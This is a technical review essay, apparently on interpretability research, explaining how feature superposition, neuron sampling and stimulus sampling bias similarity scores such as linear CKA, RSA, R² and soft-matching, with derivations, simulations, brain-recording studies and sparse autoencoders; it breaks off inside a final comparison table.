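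Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of this kind of recovery. Let k be the largest number of features active in any stimulus. Two lists with at most k active features differ in at most 2k places, so the projection matrix must not shrink such differences to nearly nothing. The restricted isometry property states this precisely. It requires

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every list x with at most 2k nonzero entries. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites Emmanuel Candès's 2008 result that recovery succeeds if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The method is to take all the lists that would produce the observed response and choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a little noise in the neurons, the recovered values are slightly wrong instead of exact.

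For k = 1, the paired system violates the property outright, because A maps the list (1, 1, 0) to zero. The triangle system has δ = 0.5, so it misses the condition too. The method still recovers its features, which is possible because the condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

Random Gaussian matrices satisfy the property with high probability if the number of neurons is at least some constant times k ln(n/k). For 1,000 features with 8 active at once, k ln(n/k) is about 39. Liu and colleagues use this quantity as a unit of system size and warn that the true threshold may differ from it by a constant factor that is not known in general. If the constant were 1, two systems with 39 neurons each could retain all 1,000 features and have an expected R² of only 0.04. If it were 3, each would need 116 neurons and the expected R² would be 0.12. Either R² would make the systems appear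 to have almost nothing in common.

### What a linear decoder needs

Choosing the list with the smallest sum requires a search, and the result is not a linear function of the neurons' activity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons a linear decoder needs. They distinguish linear representation (y = Az) from linear accessibility. A feature is linearly accessible if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons, called a probe, gives its value to within an error ε for every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

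A linear decoder can do this with a number of neurons proportional to k² log n, and it needs at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k), up to a constant. So the number of neurons it needs grows roughly with the square of k, while the number needed for sparse recovery grows roughly in proportion to k.

The square comes from interference, the small error that each active feature adds to the probes of all the others. In the worst case the k errors have the same sign, so each must be below ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random arrows have inner products of about 1/√m, so m must grow with k². To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues use the n-by-n table of every probe's response to every feature. Its rank is at most m, and a table of low rank cannot have ones on the diagonal and tiny values everywhere else. If there are too few neurons, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features.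 At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input that activates k features with same-sign responses pushes the error above ε.

Vompa points out that this guarantee covers every possible set of active features. If we fix one set and draw the feature directions at random, a number of neurons proportional to k log n is enough with high probability. The table compares the requirements for k = 8 and ε = 0.5, without noise. We calculated the two linear rows from the constants in the proofs, and they give sufficient, not minimum, numbers of neurons. The first row gives only a scale.

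| Decoder | 1,000 features | 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse recovery, k ln(n/k) | 39 | 94 |
| Linear, one fixed set of active features, 99 per cent probability | about 780 | about 1,220 |
| Linear, every set of active features | about 7,070 | about 14,150 |

With 1,000 features, the last guarantee is useless, since 1,000 neurons could hold one feature each. The lower bound doesn't apply at that size, because for k = 8 it would require an error tolerance above 1.6, larger than the features themselves. With a million features, both results are informative, and even the strictest guarantee allows about 70 features per neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty for linear decoders to many features being active at once, not to the total number of features.

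A linear decoder can also identify the active features well while explaining little of their variance. For white features, the best linear reconstruction of z from m neurons explains exactly m/n of the total variance. Take 1,000 features in 500 neurons, with 8 active at values of 1 or −1. If we read each feature with its own arrow as the probe, the reading for an inactive feature is typically about 0.13 away from 0. Together, these 992 small errors have more variance than the 8 real signals. Yet if we count a feature as active whenever its reading is beyond ±0.5, we make a mistake in only about one stimulus in ten. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) draws the same distinction between reading a value accurately and keeping the total interference below a threshold.

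Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features it can handle in the worst case. According to Vompa, the same limit applies to standard sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers usually train to recover features, because they compute each feature in a single step of this kind. Decoders that correct their estimates over several steps can handle more features.

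Features can be linearly accessible even if their arrows all point in nearly the same direction. Garg and colleagues prove this by adding one vector to every feature's arrow and a second vector to every probe. The same change can greatly alter linear CKA, even though the features stay the same. For two random systems with 1,000 white features in 100 neurons, we calculate that adding a common vector of the same length as the original arrows raises CKA from 0.09 to about 0.97. CKA rises because the sum of all the features now dominates the activity of both systems.

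### When low similarity is real

Recovery fails if too many features are active for the number of neurons. It can also fail with plenty of neurons if the arrows of particular features lie almost along one line, as those of red and round do in the paired system. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) finds that disturbances to the decoder do the most damage when the active features have highly correlated directions. A system can therefore retain most of its features and still confuse a few of them. Noise makes recovery harder because noise and interference together must stay below the error tolerance.

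Liu and colleagues accept that such failures should lower a similarity score. If one system can separate two features and another cannot, the systems really do differ. They also differ if one lacks a feature altogether, because no decoder can recover a feature whose column in A is zero.

Liu and colleagues count a feature as shared if a sparse decoder can recover it, even when the system's own next layer cannot read it. They reason that a later system could still access it. This is reasonable if the question is what information the activity contains, but recovery by an outside algorithm is not enough evidence that the two networks use the feature. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding, but this does not show that trained transformers do so.

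## Simulations in which the shared features are known

Researchers don't have a complete list of a real network's features to check a similarity score against. Liu and colleagues therefore simulated pairs of systems whose features they chose. In one experiment the two systems always had identical features, and in another they shared between 70 and 100 per cent of them.

### Identical features

The first experiment used 1,000 features and 16,384 stimuli. For each stimulus, Liu and colleagues drew a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, kept the k largest values and set the rest to zero. They then drew two projection matrices with independent standard normal entries, applied each to the same feature values, and compared the two resulting sets of activity with RSA, linear CKA and R². For each of six values of k, from 2 to 64, they varied the number of neurons m from 0.2 to 5 times k ln(n/k),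 the rough scale at which sparse recovery becomes possible. They averaged the scores over 200 pairs of matrices for each m.

The simulated averages closely followed the theoretical curves for all three scores. The scores rose steadily with the number of neurons, and the smallest systems scored close to zero despite having identical features. The table gives the theoretical values at two sizes, which we calculated from m/(m + n + 1) for linear CKA and m/n for R².

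| Active features, k | Neurons at the recovery scale | Linear CKA | R² | Neurons at five times the scale | Linear CKA | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 62 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 39 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 193 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 110 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 551 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 176 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 880 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Liu and colleagues' description of the three scores as tracking one another tightly is true of strongly compressed systems. With 880 neurons, however, R² should be almost twice as high as linear CKA, because only regression can undo the mixing of features.

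Neither formula contains k, the number of active features, so sparsity has almost no effect on the score, even though it determines whether a decoder can recover the features. For example, with 62 neurons, linear CKA is 0.06 whether 2 or 64 features are active, but 62 is five times the recovery scale in the first case and only about a third of it in the second. We therefore can't infer from a low score whether the features are still recoverable.

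The low scores don't depend on the projections being Gaussian either. Liu and colleagues derived the expected score for projections with independent entries from any distribution with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. When the entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected score is m/(m + n − 1), nearly the same as in the Gaussian case.

The simulated features are not exactly white. They are never negative, so their means are above zero, and because exactly k are active at once, each active feature makes the others slightly less likely to be active. The nonzero values are also nearly equal. When k is 8, the eight largest of 1,000 draws almost always lie above 0.98, so each feature is effectively either on or off.

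These departures from whiteness have little effect. Linear CKA centres the activity, which removes the means, and the remaining correlation between any two features is only about −0.001. RSA on raw inner products does not centre the activity, and by our calculation the non-zero means lower its score from 0.150 to 0.134 for k = 64 at the recovery scale. They make almost no difference for small k. The close match between theory and simulation is therefore good evidence that the algebra is right and that 16,384 stimuli are enough. However, the simulation contains no features that are strongly correlated or differ widely in variance, so the match is not evidence that the white-feature formulas work for such features.

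### Partly shared features

When every feature has its own neuron, RSA and linear CKA equal the feature overlap u, so two systems that share nine of their ten features score 0.90. The triangle and paired systems score lower, at 0.84, even though they share all three of their features.

The measure u is the number of shared features divided by the geometric mean of the two systems' feature counts, so it can differ from the fraction of all distinct features that are shared. Two systems with 1,000 features each, 700 of them shared, have u = 0.7, although the shared features make up only 54 per cent of the 1,300 distinct ones. If one system has 250 features and another has the same 250 plus 750 more, u is 0.5. Even without superposition, linear CKA would give this pair 0.5, while regression from the larger system to the smaller would give 1.

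In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave each system 1,000 features and varied u from 0.7 to 1. They again drew Gaussian projection matrices, but set the columns for the features that a system lacked to zero. They used 8,192 stimuli, with 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of features active at once. The number of neurons in the first system was always three times the recovery scale, while the number in the second ranged from one to three times the scale. They scored these pairs with linear CKA only.

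At every level of sparsity, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them. This happened when the fully overlapping pair had a small second system and the other pair had a larger one. Among pairs of the same size, those that shared more features scored higher. In a version of the experiment with two systems of equal size and u from 0.2 to 1, linear CKA rose steadily with u at every size.

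### Separating overlap from compression

Liu and colleagues write that the interplay between overlap and compression is hard to disentangle analytically, so they simulate it. For independent Gaussian projections, however, we can derive a simple approximation that is not in their paper.

Let the systems have m₁ and m₂ neurons and l₁ and l₂ features, of which they share l₁₂. We scale the entries of each projection matrix to have variance 1/m₁ or 1/m₂, which doesn't change the score. The average of each feature Gram matrix then has a 1 on the diagonal for every feature that the system encodes and 0 everywhere else. Because the two projections are independent, the average of tr(G₁G₂) is the trace of the product of the two averages, which is l₁₂. The average of tr(G₁²) is l₁(m₁ + l₁ + 1)/m₁, as it was for identical features, but with the system's own feature count in place of n. The same holds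 for the second system. Putting these averages into the formula for RSA and linear CKA gives

CKA ≈ u · √[ m₁/(m₁ + l₁ + 1) · m₂/(m₂ + l₂ + 1) ]

The score is the feature overlap multiplied by two compression factors, one for each system. Chun and colleagues' formula for recordings from few neurons has almost the same two factors, but uses effective dimensionality instead of the feature count.

The table applies the approximation to the second experiment. The last column gives the overlap at which a pair with the larger second system would score the same as a fully overlapping pair with the smaller second system.

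| Features active at once | Neurons at the recovery scale | Neurons at three times the scale | Full overlap, smaller second system | 70 per cent overlap, larger second system | Overlap needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 150 | 449 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10 per cent | 230 | 691 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 15 per cent | 285 | 854 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 20 per cent | 322 | 966 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

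This agrees with the reversals that Liu and colleagues plotted at all four levels of sparsity. The reversal is clear in every row when the overlap is 80 or 90 per cent. At 70 per cent it is narrow, and in the last row the approximation gives no reversal, with 0.344 for the partly overlapping pair and 0.346 for the fully overlapping one. However, the usual CKA estimator inflates both scores when there are only 8,192 stimuli. We calculate that it would give 0.38 and 0.37 in the last row, which is a reversal, but differences this small are not worth interpreting.

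When a researcher compares several candidate networks with one reference network, the reference's compression factor is the same in every comparison, so under the approximation the candidates' ranking depends only on u√[m₂/(m₂ + l₂ + 1)]. If the candidates all have the same number of features, and far fewer neurons than features, this is roughly proportional to u√m₂. A candidate that shares half of the reference's features will then score about the same as one that shares all of them but has a quarter as many neurons.

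Liu and colleagues justify using only linear CKA by noting that RSA has the same limit and that all three scores showed similar trends when the features were identical. This justification holds for RSA but not for regression, which is affected by the predictor's compression but not the target's. For the systems in the first row of the table, if the first system predicts the second, the formula from the previous section gives an R² of 0.45 with full overlap and 0.31 with 70 per cent overlap, whatever the size of the second system. The fully overlapping pair correctly scores higher. If the second system predicts the first, the fully overlapping pair has an R² of 0.15 and the other pair 0.31, so the order is reversed, by a much larger margin than with linear CKA.

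### How unfavourable random projections are

Some projections lower similarity scores more than independent Gaussian projections, which Liu and colleagues call a worst case. They note that networks with similar built-in biases may have correlated projections, which their analysis doesn't cover. For example, two systems could each encode the same four features as unit vectors in two neurons, the first at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees and the second at 135, 0, 225 and 90 degrees. If exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1 or −1 at equal odds, each system has eight different responses, so a lookup table can recover the features from either one. But any two features whose vectors are 45 degrees apart in one system are 135 degrees apart in the other, so their dot products have opposite signs. When the dot products from the two systems are multiplied pair by pair and summed, the negative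 terms from these pairs exactly cancel the positive terms from each feature paired with itself. Linear CKA and R² are therefore both 0.

The formula for random projections gives a CKA of 0.29 at this size. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, it gives 0.09, which is so low that random projections are close to the worst case.

There is much more room for scores to be higher. Suppose two systems have the same n features and equally many neurons, and that the interference between features, the off-diagonal part of G, has a correlation of r between the systems. If we keep the other assumptions about random projections, the products of off-diagonal entries no longer average to zero, and the expected score becomes approximately

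(m + r(n − 1)) / (m + n + 1)

For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the score rises from 0.09 at r = 0 to 0.18 at r = 0.1, 0.54 at r = 0.5 and 0.82 at r = 0.8. Even a correlation of 0.1 doubles the score, because there are so many off-diagonal entries.

Interference between features is strongly correlated across some trained networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained image classifiers on four datasets, using five random seeds for each design. They inserted a layer of limited width before the output and treated each class's output weights as the direction of a feature. Whenever this layer had fewer neurons than there were classes, the cosines between class directions had a correlation of at least 0.88 across seeds. These conditions favour shared geometry, because every network learned the same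 labelled classes and the directions came from the end of the network. Features in the middle layers, which the labels don't specify, could vary more.

How much the arrangement of features differs between networks also depends on the data. In a toy task with seven classes and two neurons, Stevinson and colleagues found that the arrangement varied greatly between random seeds when the inputs were uncorrelated, but was nearly identical when they were strongly correlated. The simulations of Liu and colleagues resemble the uncorrelated case. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that similarity scores between toy models typically rose after sparse autoencoders had undone the superposition, as we would expect if the models had arranged their features differently.

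*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why correlations have this effect. The paper studies autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. For a linear autoencoder, the best G is the projection onto the features' top m principal components. Two such networks trained on the same correlated data should therefore reach the same G and score 1. With white features, any m perpendicular directions are equally good, so nothing pushes two networks towards the same choice.

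Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders with a ReLU on Wikipedia text, where each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words. Words that tend to occur together received related directions, so that "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas" instead of merely interfering with it. This effect was strongest when the network had few neurons or when training penalized large weights. Therefore, although strong compression gives the lowest scores under random projections, it may make trained projections more alike.

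*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that large language models use to represent tokens, the words and word fragments they process. If we treat each token as a feature, this amounts to comparing the models' G matrices with all vectors scaled to the same length. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens, calculated the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, and correlated these cosines between models of different sizes from the same family. Most correlations were high for GPT-2 and Llama 3, but they were low for Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models use separate vectors for input and output, and the correlations were low for their input vectors but high for their output vectors.

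## The same formula in research on recording few neurons

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem even without superposition. They can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, so their similarity scores are lower than they would be for the whole area. Two papers from 2025 analyse this effect, and both treat the recorded neurons as a random sample or projection of the full population. One paper's formula is almost identical to the formula for superposition.

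### From recorded neurons to features

Chun and colleagues asked what happens to linear CKA between two large populations when a researcher records Q₁ neurons from one and Q₂ from the other. Even with many stimuli, the average score is roughly the true CKA (the score for the complete populations) multiplied by

1 / √[ (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) ]

Here γ is the effective dimensionality of each population. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a population's principal components, then

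γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

γ is 50 for a population with its variance spread evenly over 50 components, and close to 1 for a population with nearly all its variance in a single component. The formula assumes that the recorded neurons are independent draws and that all neurons have the same variance.

For superposition, we replace γ with the number of white features, n, and Q with the number of neurons, m. Two systems with identical features then score m/(m + n − 1), while the formula for Gaussian projections is m/(m + n + 1). With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, both give 0.091. The formulas differ slightly because the first assumes that all neurons have equal variance, whereas Gaussian weights make some neurons respond more strongly than others. Chun and colleagues also derive a version that allows for unequal variances, which gives exactly m/(m + n + 1) for Gaussian weights.

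The formulas agree because the two models generate data in the same way. A neuron drawn at random from a large linear population has random weights on the underlying variables, and so does a row of a random projection matrix.

If only one side of the comparison is incomplete, as when a researcher compares a partial recording with all the neurons in a network layer, only one of the two factors applies. For γ = 1,000 and 100 recorded neurons, that factor is 0.30.

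### Why the number of features can mislead

We infer that, with random projections, deflation from superposition also depends on effective dimensionality and not on the number of features. If γ is 50 and each system has 1,000 neurons, the score is 0.95 for any number of features.

Suppose the strongest feature has variance 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. By our calculation, γ is only 34 for a thousand features and 126 for a million. Two systems that each encode the million features in 1,000 neurons would score about 0.89. If the million features had equal variance, the score would be 0.001.

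However, the high score depends little on most of the features. Because linear CKA squares the variances, the ten strongest of the million features account for 94 per cent of the weight. Two systems could share only those ten and still have a high score.

The γ in the formula is the effective dimensionality of the population's activity, or of the features themselves, and estimating it from the recorded neurons alone can give too low a value. The activity of 100 neurons can't have an effective dimensionality above 100. When 100 neurons carry 1,000 white features, their activity has a γ of about 91. A researcher who put 91 into the formula instead of 1,000 would expect a score of 0.53 rather than 0.09.

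### How the neuron-corrected estimator works

Chun and colleagues also developed an estimator of CKA that corrects for the missing neurons. Up to scaling, the numerator of linear CKA is the average squared covariance over pairs of neurons, one from each system. Each term in the denominator is the same kind of average over pairs within a single system, including each neuron paired with itself. Such a self-pair contributes the neuron's squared variance, which is usually far larger than the squared covariance between two different neurons.

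With 1,000 white features, 100 neurons and Gaussian weights of variance 1, the squared covariance of two different neurons averages about 1,000, and that of a neuron with itself averages about 1,002,000. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs match a neuron with itself, but they make up 91 per cent of the sum in the denominator. They raise the average there to about 11,010. The average in the numerator is 1,000, so the ratio is 0.091.

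The neuron-corrected estimator leaves out these pairs and averages over the rest. Like an earlier correction by Song and colleagues, it also leaves out the terms that compare a stimulus with itself. The numerator needs no neuron correction if the two sets of neurons are independent samples.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated populations with a true CKA of 1. Each stimulus was a list of independent Gaussian values, and each neuron responded with a random weighted sum of them. In one setting, each list had 300 values and each population had 200 neurons. The formula predicts a score of 0.40 for this setting without neuron correction. The corrected estimator recovered the true value, even from small samples of neurons.

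If we call the 300 values features, this is the random-projection model of superposition, and we can work out what the estimator should return when two systems share only some features. Chun and colleagues give the true CKA for linear populations as

tr(C₁C₂) / √(tr(C₁²) · tr(C₂²))

where C is the covariance matrix of the neurons' weights. If a system encodes l features with independent weights of equal variance, its C has l equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression then reduces to the feature overlap u. So with random projections and white features, the neuron-corrected estimator should return u on average without recovering any feature. It would not identify which features the systems share. With unequal variances it would return a weighted overlap, in which the strongest features again dominate.

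A small bias remains even when the assumptions hold, because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Chun and colleagues found that this bias is much smaller than the one from missing neurons. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They propose using the squared distance between the two centred similarity functions instead, which has one. They also bound the variance of this estimator, at a rate that depends on the numbers of stimuli and neurons but not on the dimension of the stimulus space. For white features and random projections on a common scale, we calculate that the squared distance is proportional to the number of features that only one of the systems encodes.

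### How sampling distorts the main components

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, by Kang, Canatar and Chung, explains the loss in terms of the eigenvectors of a stimulus similarity matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the stimuli, and its eigenvalue measures how much variance the pattern carries. With few recorded neurons, the eigenvectors of the sample differ from those of the population. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues keep most of their direction, but those with small eigenvalues mix with many others and keep little of their original pattern. CKA and CCA both depend on how well the eigenvectors of two systems align, so this mixing lowers both.

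In the simplest case, one eigenvalue is large and all the others equal 1. The large component stays recognizable in the sample only if its eigenvalue is above a threshold set by the ratio of stimuli to neurons. Below the threshold, the component spreads over all the others.

Kang and colleagues use this theory to estimate the similarity between populations from a sample of neurons. They assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, meaning that each is proportional to its rank raised to a fixed negative exponent. They fit this exponent to the sample's eigenvalues, use the fitted law to calculate how far each eigenvector should have drifted, and then search for the population overlaps that best explain the observed ones. When two simulated populations were identical, the method returned a similarity close to 1 with about 20 neurons.

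The correction recovers the strongest components but not the weak ones. This matters little for CKA, which gives the weak components little weight, or for their version of CCA, which uses only the top ten. It would matter if the features were white, because all the eigenvalues would then be nearly equal and no component would stand out enough to be recovered from a sample of neurons.

Sampling few neurons can also reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, one that matched mainly the brain's three strongest components and one that matched the next three. The second model had the higher CCA with the full population, but it scored below the first with 200 stimuli and only 30 neurons.

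### Recordings from visual cortex

Chun and colleagues applied their estimator to recordings that Papale and colleagues made from two monkeys viewing natural images. The electrodes, 1,046 in one monkey and 960 in the other, covered V1, an early stage of visual processing; V4, an intermediate stage; and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage that responds to the kinds of objects in an image. Each electrode picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, so one "neuron" in this analysis is a small group of neurons.

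They first split the electrodes in one area of one monkey into two random sets, for which the true CKA should be 1 on average. The usual estimators gave much lower values that depended heavily on the number of electrodes. The neuron-corrected estimator stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes. Its estimates of the CKA between the two monkeys were about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

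The decline from V1 to IT remained after the correction, so a random shortage of electrodes doesn't explain it. The monkeys may really differ more in IT. Because the electrodes sit in arrays at particular places, they may also have sampled different kinds of neurons in each animal. *Contravariance Theory* notes that such biased sampling changes the weighting of the similarity matrix however many neurons are recorded, and that no correction can restore a class of features that the electrodes missed. Splitting the electrodes within one monkey would not reveal this bias, because both halves come from the same arrays. Noise is another possible cause. Chun and colleagues found that IT responses varied more from one presentation of an image to the next, and noise that neighbouring electrodes share could lower the score between monkeys without lowering it within one.

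Chun and colleagues also compared each area with the layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. With the corrected estimator, V1 matched early layers better than IT matched late layers. But similarity between the monkeys fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT, so relative to that benchmark the networks matched all three areas about equally well. The uncorrected scores could not have shown this reliably, because those for V4 and IT were still rising even with every available electrode.

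Kang and colleagues compared 32 vision models with recordings from V2, the area after V1. They used only 20 of the 103 recorded neurons, to mimic a small experiment. The inferred scores were consistently higher than the raw ones, and the correction changed the ranking of some models. This is weaker evidence than the split electrodes provide, because the true similarity between a model and V2 is unknown. Comparing the scores inferred from 20 neurons with the raw scores from all 103 would have been a partial check.

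### A network layer is not a sample

The matching formulas do not justify applying the neuron correction to every pair of networks. The correction estimates what the unrecorded neurons in a recording would add, but a researcher studying a network layer already has all of its neurons. Chun and colleagues treat a layer as fully observed, as do Kang and colleagues when they compare a network with a brain. If layers are treated this way, two layers that randomly pack the same 1,000 white features into 100 neurons each have a true CKA of 0.09, and there is no sampling error to correct.

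A corrected score for two whole layers would estimate how similar the layers would be if they were far wider and their extra neurons followed the same distributions as the existing ones. For random projections, this similarity is u, because the interference between features averages out as the layers widen. Trained networks may behave differently, since a wider network may learn new features or arrange the old ones in another way.

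The same reasoning applies to brain recordings if the brain area is itself in superposition. The estimator averages over pairs of different neurons, whether the recording covers a hundred neurons or the whole area. Suppose two areas each randomly pack the same million white features into 100,000 neurons. The CKA between the complete areas is 0.09, but the neuron-corrected estimate from a sample would average about 1, because the correction would remove the deflation caused by superposition as well as by sampling.

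Trained neurons are also not independent draws. Training adjusts them together, often so that they don't duplicate one another, and this can break the estimator. In a system with white features where red, round and moving each have their own neuron, no two neurons covary. Removing the same-neuron pairs then makes the denominator zero, so the corrected score is undefined. The triangle and paired systems have the same problem. Rotating the paired system by 45 degrees makes its two neurons covary and the denominator positive. The neuron-corrected estimator therefore lacks the rotation invariance that makes ordinary linear CKA attractive.

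The correction also requires the interference in the two systems to be independent. If their interference has a correlation of r, we calculate that the corrected score for n identical features in m neurons is about 1 + r(n − 1)/m. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, that is 2 for r = 0.1 and 6 for r = 0.5. A researcher who saw a score well above 1 would at least know that the assumptions had failed. The error would be harder to notice if the two systems shared only half their features, with r = 0.1 among the shared ones. Their corrected score would be about 0.75, which looks like a plausible overlap but is 50% higher than the true value of 0.5.

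### Few stimuli push scores the other way

A shortage of stimuli raises the usual CKA estimate, while a shortage of neurons lowers it. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 1,024 stimuli. One table had 1,024 neurons, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. As the second table gained neurons, the uncorrected score rose from about 0.07 to 0.71, according to the standard approximation, while the score with the stimulus correction stayed at zero. The uncorrected score approaches 1 when both tables have far more neurons than stimuli.

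Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared ResNet18 and CORnet-S with brain scans (fMRI) of three people who had viewed images from 720 categories. When they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images, the uncorrected CKA fell only slightly, while the stimulus-corrected CKA fell to zero, as it should. Only the corrected version showed the familiar pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones.

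Murphy and colleagues took these results to mean that the stimulus correction removes the dependence on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues point out that this holds only when the true CKA is zero. Missing neurons multiply the true CKA by a factor below 1, which leaves a CKA of zero unchanged. When two systems are similar, the stimulus-corrected score still falls as fewer neurons are recorded.

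The table gives our calculations of the average scores for systems that each randomly pack 1,000 white Gaussian features into 100 neurons.

| Estimator | Stimuli | No shared features | Identical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 100 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Uncorrected | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Uncorrected | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Stimulus-corrected | any number | 0 | 0.09 |
| Stimulus- and neuron-corrected | any number | 0 | 1 |

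With 100 stimuli, the uncorrected score is nearly the same for identical features as for entirely different ones. The values for the corrected estimators are approximate averages, and a single estimate from few stimuli and neurons can lie well above or below them.

The objections to neuron correction for whole layers don't apply to stimulus correction, because an experiment's stimuli are usually a sample from a much larger set. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used the stimulus correction on network layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons with 25,000 samples. After shuffling, the corrected CKA was at most 0.00054.

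## Small trained networks with known features

Trained networks may arrange their features less randomly than the random projections used in the simulations, and a proof that sparse recovery is possible does not provide a decoder that can do it. Two groups addressed both problems by training small networks on artificial features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla trained toy autoencoders with 64 features. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 features. Both groups recovered the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured similarity before and after recovery. The studies are not independent, since Longon, Klindt and Khosla are also among Liu's coauthors.

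### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites the activity of m neurons as a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one stimulus. It then rebuilds the activity from the latents:

ẑ = TopK(Ey + b)

ŷ = Dẑ + c

Each row of the encoder matrix E is a probe that computes one latent's reading as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, and the list b adds a constant to each reading. TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is a direction in activity space, and the rebuilt activity ŷ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the squared difference between the original activity y and ŷ. The researcher supplies the activity but not the features. If the activity comes from sparse features, the SAE can rebuild it well from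 only k directions by matching the columns of D to the feature directions.

Suppose exactly one of red, round and moving is active in each stimulus, with value 1. We give each system's SAE k = 1 and no constants, and use each feature's arrow as both its probe and its decoder direction. In the triangle system, a red stimulus gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. TopK keeps the 1, and the decoder returns the red arrow. In the paired system, the readings are 1, −1 and 0, and TopK again keeps red. The two SAEs therefore produce identical latents from different activity. The paired system's SAE can identify the active feature only because features are never negative. Otherwise, red at 1 and round at −1 would produce the same activity. Both studies used non-negative features.

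Interference can still distort the values. If red and moving are both active in the triangle system, the readings are 0.5 for red, −1 for round and 0.5 for moving. With k = 2, TopK keeps the right two latents, but at half their true values.

Other SAEs make latents sparse by penalizing their total size during training, and the researcher has to tune the penalty. TopK sets the number of active latents directly. Longon and colleagues took the design from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which compared SAEs with 128 active latents on language models. For a given reconstruction error, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did.

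A latent that never reaches the top k stays at zero and is called dead. To revive dead latents, the design adds a second term to the training objective that rewards them for rebuilding whatever the active ones missed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this removes almost all dead latents by the end of training. Longon and colleagues also used this term, and before scoring they deleted any latents that were still dead, since a latent that is always zero has no correlation with anything.

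### Matching neurons one by one

Longon and colleagues mainly used a score that is stricter than RSA, linear CKA or regression. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed it to test whether individual neurons in two networks respond alike. For systems with N₁ and N₂ neurons, the soft-matching score is

max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i of the first system and neuron j of the second. P is a table of non-negative weights whose rows each sum to 1/N₁ and whose columns each sum to 1/N₂. When the systems are the same size, the best P pairs each neuron with exactly one partner, and the score is the average correlation within pairs. When the sizes differ, a neuron can divide its weight among several partners.

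The limit on each column prevents one neuron from being matched with every neuron in the other network. A simpler score, semi-matching, has no such limit and pairs each neuron with its most correlated neuron in the other network. Khosla and Williams point out that semi-matching therefore tends to make a large network look similar to any other network. In their example, two small networks score 0 with each other, yet both score 1 with a third network twice their size.

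Mixing features within neurons lowers the soft-matching score. Suppose the features are white, one system gives each feature its own neuron, and each neuron in the other system mixes n features with equal positive weights. If each mixed neuron has variance 1, its weights are 1/√n. Its correlation is therefore 1/√n with the dedicated neuron for each feature it mixes and 0 with every other dedicated neuron. The soft-matching score is then at most 1/√n, and it reaches this maximum if every feature feeds the same number of mixed neurons. With three features per neuron, the maximum is 0.58.

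This derivation does not require superposition. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, the soft-matching score with a system that has one neuron per feature is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the two systems differ only by a rotation. The table compares our calculations for this case and others, assuming white features.

| Systems compared | Soft-matching | Linear CKA | R² |
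|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on the neuron axes, and the same two at 45 degrees to them | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
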